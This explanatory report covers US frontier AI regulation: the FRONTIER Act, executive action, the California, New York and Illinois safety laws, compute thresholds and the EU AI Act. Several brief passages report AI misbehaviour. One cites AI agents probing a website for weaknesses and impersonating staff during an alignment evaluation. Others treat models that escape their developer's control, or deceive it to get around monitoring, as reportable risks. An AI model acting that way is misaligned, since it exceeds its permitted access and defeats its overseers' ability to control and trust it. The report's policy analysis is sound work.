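# Frontier AI model regulation in the United States: federal bills, state laws, executive action and the EU AI Act

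## What counts as regulating a frontier AI model, and who in the United States can do it?

Frontier AI regulation places legal duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, regardless of how the models are later used. These duties range from publishing safety procedures to halting a model on government orders. As of early December 2026, the United States Congress has enacted no such law, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both taken executive action. The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026.

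### Models, weights and release

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data and adaptable to many different tasks. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. During training, a computer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called model weights, so that its outputs come closer to the wanted ones. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough hardware can run the model, train it further or strip out its safeguards, so lawmakers treat the theft of weights as a serious incident in its own right.

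Most American lawmakers identify the few models that worry them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model above that threshold, counting later rounds of training as well as the original run. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained or begun training such a model, so the law can cover a company before it has a finished product. People disagree about whether compute is a good proxy for danger.

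A developer can release a finished model to outsiders through an app, through a paid connection to its servers, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Statutes often call this deployment. The FRONTIER Act's definition excludes giving a model to another party mainly for that party to develop or evaluate, so a company that lends a model to outside testers has not deployed it under the Act.

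The developer can also keep the model and use it internally, for instance to write the company's own software. Internal use matters more than it once did because frontier models now write their own internal code, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A law that applied only after release would miss a powerful model that its developer never released. The FRONTIER Act covers both release and internal use.

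### Rules on the developer and rules on the user

Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants and a hospital uses the same model to summarize patients' records. A rule on use binds the employer or the hospital. It might require the employer to tell applicants about the software, or the hospital to have a doctor check each summary. A rule on the model binds the company that trained it, whether or not any employer or hospital uses it. Frontier rules are rules on the model, because the harms their drafters have in mind, such as help with building a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control, don't depend on the customer's industry.

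American drafters usually draw the distinction between developers and deployers. The FRONTIER Act's section on state law defines a developer as an entity that builds, trains or owns a model, for its own use or for others, and excludes an entity that is "solely a deployer". An employer that rents access to somebody else's model is a deployer. A company that trains a model and also sells a hiring tool built on it is a developer. A start-up that downloads a large model and retrains it is harder to classify, since the bill counts the original training and the later modification together when it measures compute. The classification matters because the bill would limit what states can require of developers but leave them free to regulate deployers and users under consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and other laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*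 (2026), from the telecommunications news site Broadband Breakfast, raised the concern that this freedom might not survive if courts read "developer" broadly.

Two kinds of law resemble frontier regulation but fall outside it. The first is rules for developers that address something other than catastrophic risk. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, as Saxena noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The second is federal law on the use of AI. Congress has passed some laws of this kind, including the defense authorization act for 2026, which contains provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The claim that Congress has not acted therefore means only that it has not imposed general duties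 on the companies that train frontier models.

### Statutes, rules, orders and promises

American government has four main tools for dealing with such a company, and they differ greatly in what they can compel and how easily they can be undone.

A statute is the most durable form of regulation, because removing it takes another statute or a court ruling that it violates the Constitution. An act of Congress can bind private companies directly and be enforced with fines, court injunctions and prison. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day that a developer breaks its reporting duties, and up to ten years in prison for willfully violating an emergency order. States can also pass statutes, without permission from Congress.

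Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, which it can do because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or courts can infer from a federal law that Congress intended to, as Adkins and Pepper explain in *Federal Preemption* (2023).

Agency rules are the next most durable form of regulation. Congress usually delegates technical details to an agency, and a valid rule made under that delegation binds people and courts as a statute does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The agency ordinarily has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it issues the final version. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety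 procedures through this process. Much of what the law required in practice would therefore depend on rules that have not yet been written.

An agency can make binding rules only if a statute authorizes it to. It can repeal its own rule, but it generally has to go through the same procedure it used to make it. Congress can override the rule by statute. According to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's primer (2021), courts can also set the rule aside if the agency exceeded the power Congress gave it, infringed a constitutional right or skipped a required step.

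An executive order is a written directive from the president. It has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). Courts judge challenges to a president's authority using a three-part test from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 case over President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. It is uncertain when Congress has been silent, as it has been on general safety duties for frontier developers.

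That leaves a president two options. The first is to ask developers to cooperate, as Trump did in a June 2026 order that invites them to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The second is to compel them under an older statute that Congress wrote for another purpose. That same month, the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls before the end of the month, and members of Congress from both parties demanded to know their legal basis. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts both episodes.

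Executive orders are easy to undo, since any later president can revoke one and Congress can nullify one that rests on power it delegated. They are also a poor tool against state law. When Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". The order directed federal agencies to challenge those laws and to use federal funding as leverage, which is some evidence that its drafters knew it could not block the laws directly.

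A company can end its part in a voluntary agreement by ceasing to comply. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The Associated Press noted that the accord also left open the possibility of later regulation. In June, the same month as the controls on Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of a new family of models to vetted partners. A company in that position may not feel entirely free to refuse, even when the request is voluntary.

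### How a House bill becomes law

Members of Congress sometimes publish a discussion draft to collect objections before they introduce a bill. The draft has no bill number, and neither chamber can pass it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, praised Obernolte and Trahan for publishing one and for incorporating improvements before introduction.

Once a member introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker refers it to the committee or committees responsible for its subject. A committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full House, or it may do nothing, and most bills go no further. A bill that leaves committee needs a majority vote in the House. The Senate must then pass the same text, and on most bills ending debate takes 60 of 100 senators. The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds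 vote in each chamber. Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end must be reintroduced in the next Congress.

The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly through Congress. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. They split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to Saxena. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and also to the Science Committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By mid-September none of the package had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. He hoped then for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November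 and a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

Then the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The present Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any version that has not passed by then, under a new number.

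Drafts and bills are easy to confuse. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. The bill that followed has no three-year term and limits states on fewer subjects. Yet at a Washington panel on December 1, a Utah legislator still criticized the three-year provision as part of the frontier proposal (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

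### The five recurring duties

State laws, federal bills and the EU's rules differ in many details, but they draw on the same five duties. The FRONTIER Act contains all five, and other texts contain some of them.

- Publish a safety framework. The developer writes down how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and publishes the document. In the FRONTIER Act, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.
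- Disclose at release. When it releases a new model, the developer publishes a transparency report (often called a model card) on the model's intended uses, its limits and the results of risk assessments.
- Report incidents. The developer tells the government about critical safety incidents, which include the theft of model weights and loss of control of a model.
- Submit to outside assessment. This can mean an audit, in which an outsider checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. It can also mean a judgment on whether the safeguards are good enough, which the FRONTIER Act assigns to independent verification organizations, private assessors that the government licenses. A company with a weak framework could pass the audit and still fail the verification.
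- Obey a stop order. The government can suspend or restrict a model for a limited time. The FRONTIER Act calls this an emergency order and extends it to a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

Frameworks, disclosures and incident reports mostly produce information and leave the company to decide whether to release a model, while a stop order takes that decision away from the company.

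### What is in force in December 2026

The binding rules are the frontier safety statutes of California, New York and Illinois, not all of which have taken effect, and the EU AI Act, which applies to companies that offer their models in Europe. Proposals before Congress include the FRONTIER Act and competing ideas, which Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes as ranging from a mandatory "kill switch" for shutting systems down to a ban on superintelligence. Lawmakers have not agreed on which ideas belong in a final bill. The September accord and the pre-release review in Trump's June order are voluntary.

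## Why regulate models instead of uses, and does training compute pick out the right ones?

Jay Obernolte argued for more than a year before introducing the FRONTIER Act that government should regulate AI sector by sector, according to what people use it for. Nextgov's *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation* (2025) reported his argument in April 2025, and he was still making it in February 2026. But his bill puts duties on the companies that train models, whatever the use. The two positions are compatible because they deal with different harms.

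### The case for rules on use

At the Incompas Policy Summit in Washington, Obernolte said that a model that is unacceptably risky in a pacemaker could be completely harmless in a video game. "Same model, two different deployments, completely different risk profiles," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte bipartisan sector by sector AI regulation is the way forward*. An official who looks only at the model can't tell which risk it poses, and applying the same rules to both uses would either burden the game studio needlessly or endanger the patient. Whitford (2026), in *US Representative Obernolte calls for ‘hub and spoke’ AI legislation*, dated the speech to February 5 and described a federal framework that would leave room for sector-specific rules.

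Obernolte also argued that it would be much easier to teach the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about AI than to teach a new agency everything the FDA knows about patient safety. The FDA had already processed more than a thousand applications for AI in medical devices, he told the head of Siemens USA in an August 2025 podcast (transcript in Humpton, *A balanced vision for regulating AI*). In his plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models under voluntary agreements, would develop testing methods and give them to the sector regulators as a "regulatory toolbox".

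The FDA's record only partly supports this argument. The agency sorts AI devices into the same three risk classes as other devices, but it does not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Its thousand applications are therefore mostly evidence about narrower software, and weaker evidence of how a sector regulator would cope with a model that can write, program and give medical advice.

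Obernolte himself saw that the approach is harder to apply to consumer chatbots. In the Siemens interview, he described a pair of robot arms on a factory floor, taped off to keep people out. A regulator can list most of what might go wrong there, but can't do the same for a chatbot. Obernolte's first example of an open-ended worry was that a chatbot might help someone build a biological weapon.

### The case for rules on the model

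The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers three kinds of incident, each hard to prevent by regulating use. The first is help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. Someone who wants to kill people with a pathogen is already willing to break the law, so another rule on how they may use a chatbot will hardly stop them, but the company that trained the chatbot can make it refuse to help.

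The second is a cyberattack or other serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A rule on users would not deter such an attack if no user chose it. The third is a model that evades the control of its developer or user, which can happen before the model has any customers. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives therefore covers risks from developing and storing a model as well as from using it. Large developers would have to explain how they decide whether to use a new model internally, and they would have to report catastrophic risks from that use.

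Some evidence suggests that trouble can start as early as testing. *Our latest work*, the publications page of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists a November 2026 report on three incidents during another company's alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. AI agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. They reached no private data, so the harm was small. But because the incidents happened during testing, a rule on how hospitals or employers use AI would not have applied.

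*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that rules on models are also cheaper to enforce, because only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year. Watching those companies takes far fewer inspectors than watching everyone who uses their products.

This advantage may not last long for any given capability. Open models that run on a personal computer trail the leading models by less than a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Once a capability has spread that far, the company that first developed it cannot control the copies. If the law doesn't cover the makers of open models, rules on the leading companies would do more to delay the spread of a dangerous capability than to prevent it.

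On balance, the argument for model-level rules is strong for these three kinds of incident and weak for most other harms. People who know about hiring or pacemakers are still better placed to handle a biased hiring tool or a faulty pacemaker. But uses matter even under the FRONTIER Act. It treats safeguards as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody can estimate those benefits without considering how people will use the model.

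### How to count training compute

A law on models needs some way to say which models it covers. American bills and the EU AI Act both start from training compute, with lines at 10^26 and 10^25 operations respectively. The European Commission (2025) gives a standard approximation for large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is roughly the number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token during training. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) happen while the model makes a prediction, and about four more happen while the training program works out how to adjust the parameter.

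Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. Only active parameters count because many large models use only part of the network for each token, and the rest does no arithmetic for that token. The estimated training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations. That is six times the EU threshold and 60 percent of the American one.

Suppose the company then adds a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. If that takes another 5 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act because the act counts later training too. If the act counted only the original run, the model would not qualify.

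A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware. The Commission multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. In one of its examples, a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half of peak speed uses 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At the same rate, 10^26 operations would take about 56 million chip-hours, or roughly 26,000 H100s running for three months. A training run that large is hard to hide from whoever owns the data center, which is part of the reason for using compute as a regulatory trigger.

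The count is less exact than the formulas suggest. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, so the true total for the model in the example could be anywhere from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, on either side of the American threshold. The total also depends on which computing counts. When a company uses a model to write training data that it keeps private, the Commission includes the computing spent on writing it, even for samples the company discarded. It leaves out safety tests and failed experiments. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't mention training data written by models, so the same model could have different totals under the Act and the Commission's rules.

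### Which models the two lines catch

Epoch AI used public information to identify 33 models that developers had probably trained with at least 10^25 operations by about the middle of 2025. It estimated that only two of them used more than 10^26. Epoch's figures below show how much guesswork goes into an outside estimate.

| Model | Estimated operations | Epoch's confidence | Above the EU line (10^25) | Above the US line (10^26) |
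|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | Yes | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Yes | Perhaps |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | Yes | Yes |
| o3 | No figure | Speculative | Probably | Unknown |

When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often infers the compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large would be enough to put GPT-4.5 above the American threshold. A commenter in the online discussion *How to update if pre training is dead* put GPT-4.5 at 100 to 200 times the compute of two models trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, which would make it 3 × 10^26 or more. Epoch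 estimated Claude Opus 4 at 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it too could fall on either side of the threshold.

A developer knows how much compute it used to train a model far better than outsiders do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing threshold rules rely on companies' own reports. No government the paper examined had an independent technical way to check the reported compute or to confirm that a company had disclosed all its training runs.

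The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though the 2030 figure ranges from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. The projection also counts a base model and its later variants as one, while a law might count them separately. But the number rose in every scenario, so a threshold that at first covers a handful of companies may soon cover more.

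### Where compute and capability come apart

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks and probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then post-train it with methods that include reinforcement learning. From about September 2024, new post-training methods let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

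A law that ranks models by compute could therefore cover a weaker model and miss its stronger successor. GPT-5 wasn't the only example. Epoch found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Three times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is about 6 × 10^25 operations, so most of the best models would have fallen below the American threshold. Even if their developer counted as a frontier developer, these models might still be left out, because the safety framework that the FRONTIER Act requires has to cover only the developer's frontier models.

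Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. Post-training had been such a small part of total compute that developers could scale it up without adding much to the total. Epoch expected it to account for most of the total within about a year, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If that was right, the gap has since narrowed for the leading companies.

This objection is harder to dismiss for companies further behind. The smaller models that the commenter compared with GPT-4.5 were DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models that used about 3 × 10^24 operations in pre-training. The formula gives a similar figure for the DeepSeek model, 3.3 × 10^24, based on 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens. That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Whether this matters depends on what such models can do. According to *The Closing Window*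 (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models still need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the line remain harmless. Distributed training weakens the first condition by spreading one large run over many small clusters, and efficiency gains weaken the second.

Compute thresholds can also miss distilled models. In distillation, a company uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one, which picks up much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The European Commission doesn't count the larger model's training compute towards the smaller one's total. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts changes a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", but a distilled model can be a new model with its own training run, and the definition doesn't specify whether the larger model's compute carries over. If one company trains both models, the law at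 least covers the larger one. If a rival distills a model from the answers it gets as an ordinary customer, the law may cover neither the rival nor its model.

Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold rules and found that none imposed a duty based on this kind of computing, known as inference. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't count it either. A model could therefore stay below the threshold and still perform like a larger one for a customer willing to pay for the extra computing time. Epoch reported in November 2026 that capacity for the inference that AI agents need had grown 4.6-fold in a year, so more customers will be able to do this.

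### Why lawmakers use compute anyway

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges most of these weaknesses but still finds advantages in using compute. There are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, data center operators may be able to verify it, and a company can estimate it before the model exists. The last advantage matters most if lawmakers worry about what happens during training, because a law triggered by test results can't apply until there is something to test.

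People with rather different interests give similar advice on using compute. The report concludes that it may work best as an initial filter, an easy way to find the companies that deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* also recommends it as a pre-screen. An industry submission on the EU's rules, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, supports compute as an imperfect stand-in "for now".

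The advice to use compute as a first filter deals with only half of the problem. A closer review can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but it won't find a dangerous model that the filter misses, because it applies only to models above the threshold. GPT-5, distillation and cheap training are all examples of such misses.

### Triggers based on capability, company or spending

An alternative to a compute threshold is to define frontier models by what they can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. This definition would have covered GPT-5 regardless of its training compute, and the cutoff rises as models improve.

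A capability-based definition also has problems. The industry submission argues that benchmarks saturate (the best models all score near the maximum), are constantly replaced, and have no standard procedure for running them. A company relying on benchmarks alone couldn't be sure whether the law applied to it. The submission therefore proposes a capability test as an optional alternative to compute. A definition relative to the frontier also stops covering older models as the frontier advances, even though a model that can help with a biological weapon is just as dangerous two years later. It may also cover more than its drafters want. If open models on personal computers trail the frontier by less than a year, as Epoch found, some of them would count as frontier AI.

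Lawmakers could instead set thresholds by company size, but the California report considers generic thresholds of this kind undesirable in the current landscape. Size is a poor guide to the hazard because a large company may train only modest models and a small one may train a dangerous model. Spending on AI development is a better guide because it includes the experiments behind a model as well as the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. A spending threshold would have captured that growth, which a threshold based on the final run's compute would have missed.

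The FRONTIER Act uses revenue and spending only to decide which frontier developers carry heavier duties. A company that has never begun training a model above the compute threshold of 10^26 stays outside the Act, however much it spends.

### Who can move the line

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary for AI Security "increase" the compute threshold by regulation but gives no power to lower it. The Under Secretary must review the threshold at least every two years to determine whether an increase is warranted. The choice of "increase" seems deliberate, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office also describes a power to increase.

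Letting officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it has some advantages. Computing gets cheaper, so more companies cross a fixed threshold each year, including some that nobody meant to regulate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* says the 10^26 threshold is supposed to rise so that it affects only a small number of systems. Officials who can't lower the threshold also can't extend the law to new companies without going back to Congress, which gives start-ups and universities some certainty.

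But the section's own criteria could justify lowering the threshold as well as raising it. The Under Secretary is to set it so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't, taking into account advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Suppose a new technique lets a company use 2 × 10^25 operations to build a model as dangerous as one that used to need 2 × 10^26. Under the bill's criteria the threshold should come down, but she would have no power to lower it, so Congress would have to pass another statute.

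The threshold is expected to serve two purposes that can conflict. To cover only the few most advanced models, it should rise with the frontier. To cover every model above a certain level of danger, it should fall as efficiency improves, unless society gets better at defending itself. Section 3(f) states the second purpose but grants only the power suited to the first.

The EU gives its officials more discretion. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't need full approval from Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities", and the developer can contest the resulting classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it decides, on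 its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It weighs factors including the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the kinds of input and output the model handles, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10^24 operations. Compute is an especially poor guide in biology, because models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of it. Epoch searched for biology models above 10^25 operations and found none that a developer had publicly disclosed. The paper doesn't report that the Commission has designated ESM3, and critics could reasonably ask whether a specialized biology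 model counts as general-purpose. The Commission could at least consider the question, whereas no official could bring ESM3 under the FRONTIER Act, because its training compute is a hundredth of that bill's threshold.

Because of the EU's flexibility, a company with a model below 10^25 operations can't be certain that it will stay outside the stricter European rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company below 10^26 could rely on its own count of training compute.

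## What do the state frontier laws already require?

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted require much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. Their wording matters outside those states because the June 2026 federal draft took some of its transparency provisions almost verbatim from California's law (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

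### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could fully shut the model down. A full shutdown meant halting the training run and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

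The bill would also have required the developer to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

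The attorney general could have sued over violations that killed or injured people, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A court could then have ordered the developer to stop, awarded damages and imposed a penalty. The penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation.

Newsom gave two main reasons for the veto. The bill selected models by size and cost, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security, since a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not people were using the model in a high-risk setting.

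Both objections also apply to SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed a year later. It has the same 10^26 threshold and doesn't consider how a model is used. It differs from the vetoed bill mainly in the duties it imposes. It doesn't forbid the release of a risky model, and it doesn't require a shutdown capability or an audit. SB 53 followed the recommendations of the California report on frontier policy, which was written by a working group that Newsom convened after the veto. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and said that it relied on transparency.

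### What the three laws have in common

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had its own coverage test, which included a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. Legislators replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

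The three texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. Their compute threshold and their definitions of frontier developer and catastrophic risk closely match those in the FRONTIER Act. All three define a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

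| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Above 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models at least partly developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Report at release | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
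| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Registration and fee | No | Large developers, renewed every two years | Large developers, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
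| Body receiving reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with later dates as above |

The safety framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. Each company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalize it for not following them.

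A company that promises more in its framework is at greater risk of breaking the law. For example, if one company promises to test for biological-weapons knowledge before every release, a rival promises only to "consider" biological risks, and both release a model without the test, only the first has broken the law. Bullock says a company can comply in California with a document that covers every required item but explains very little, and he cites xAI's framework as an example. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

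The requirements for release reports similarly depend on the developer's size. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Normally every three months, it must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, which stays confidential.

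### Gaps in the shared text

The three state laws define a critical safety incident more narrowly than the term suggests. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and nobody had yet been harmed, none of the laws would require a report. By the time someone was harmed, a report could do little to contain the theft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June federal draft did not require actual harm.

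One exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which can trigger a report before anyone is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it shows such an increase.

All three laws require smaller frontier developers to publish release reports and disclose incidents, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that hid a deadly incident would be breaking the law but would not face these fines, though prosecutors might have other laws to use against it.

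The whistleblower sections in California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, even if the danger breaks no law. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it. In California, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

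These sections do not cover an ordinary software engineer who notices a danger. General whistleblower laws may protect the engineer, but mostly for reporting a violation of law. RAISE has no whistleblower section, so safety staff in New York must also rely on general law.

### Audits in Illinois

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit. Large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the company can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

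The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section of the law that covers the framework, release reports and related duties. The report must also describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

Because the audit checks only compliance, an auditor in the example above could fault the company that skipped its promised biological test and pass the rival that never promised one. State officials may also see less than the auditor did, because the law gives the Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general access to the report "with redactions". But another section exempts unredacted copies in their possession from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

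The Illinois law's duties also start in an awkward order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the framework and audit duties begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law. The law sets no later date for release reports, so a large developer that releases a model in 2027 apparently has to summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice, the developer should be able to use the framework that California already requires.

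### Registration and rulemaking in New York

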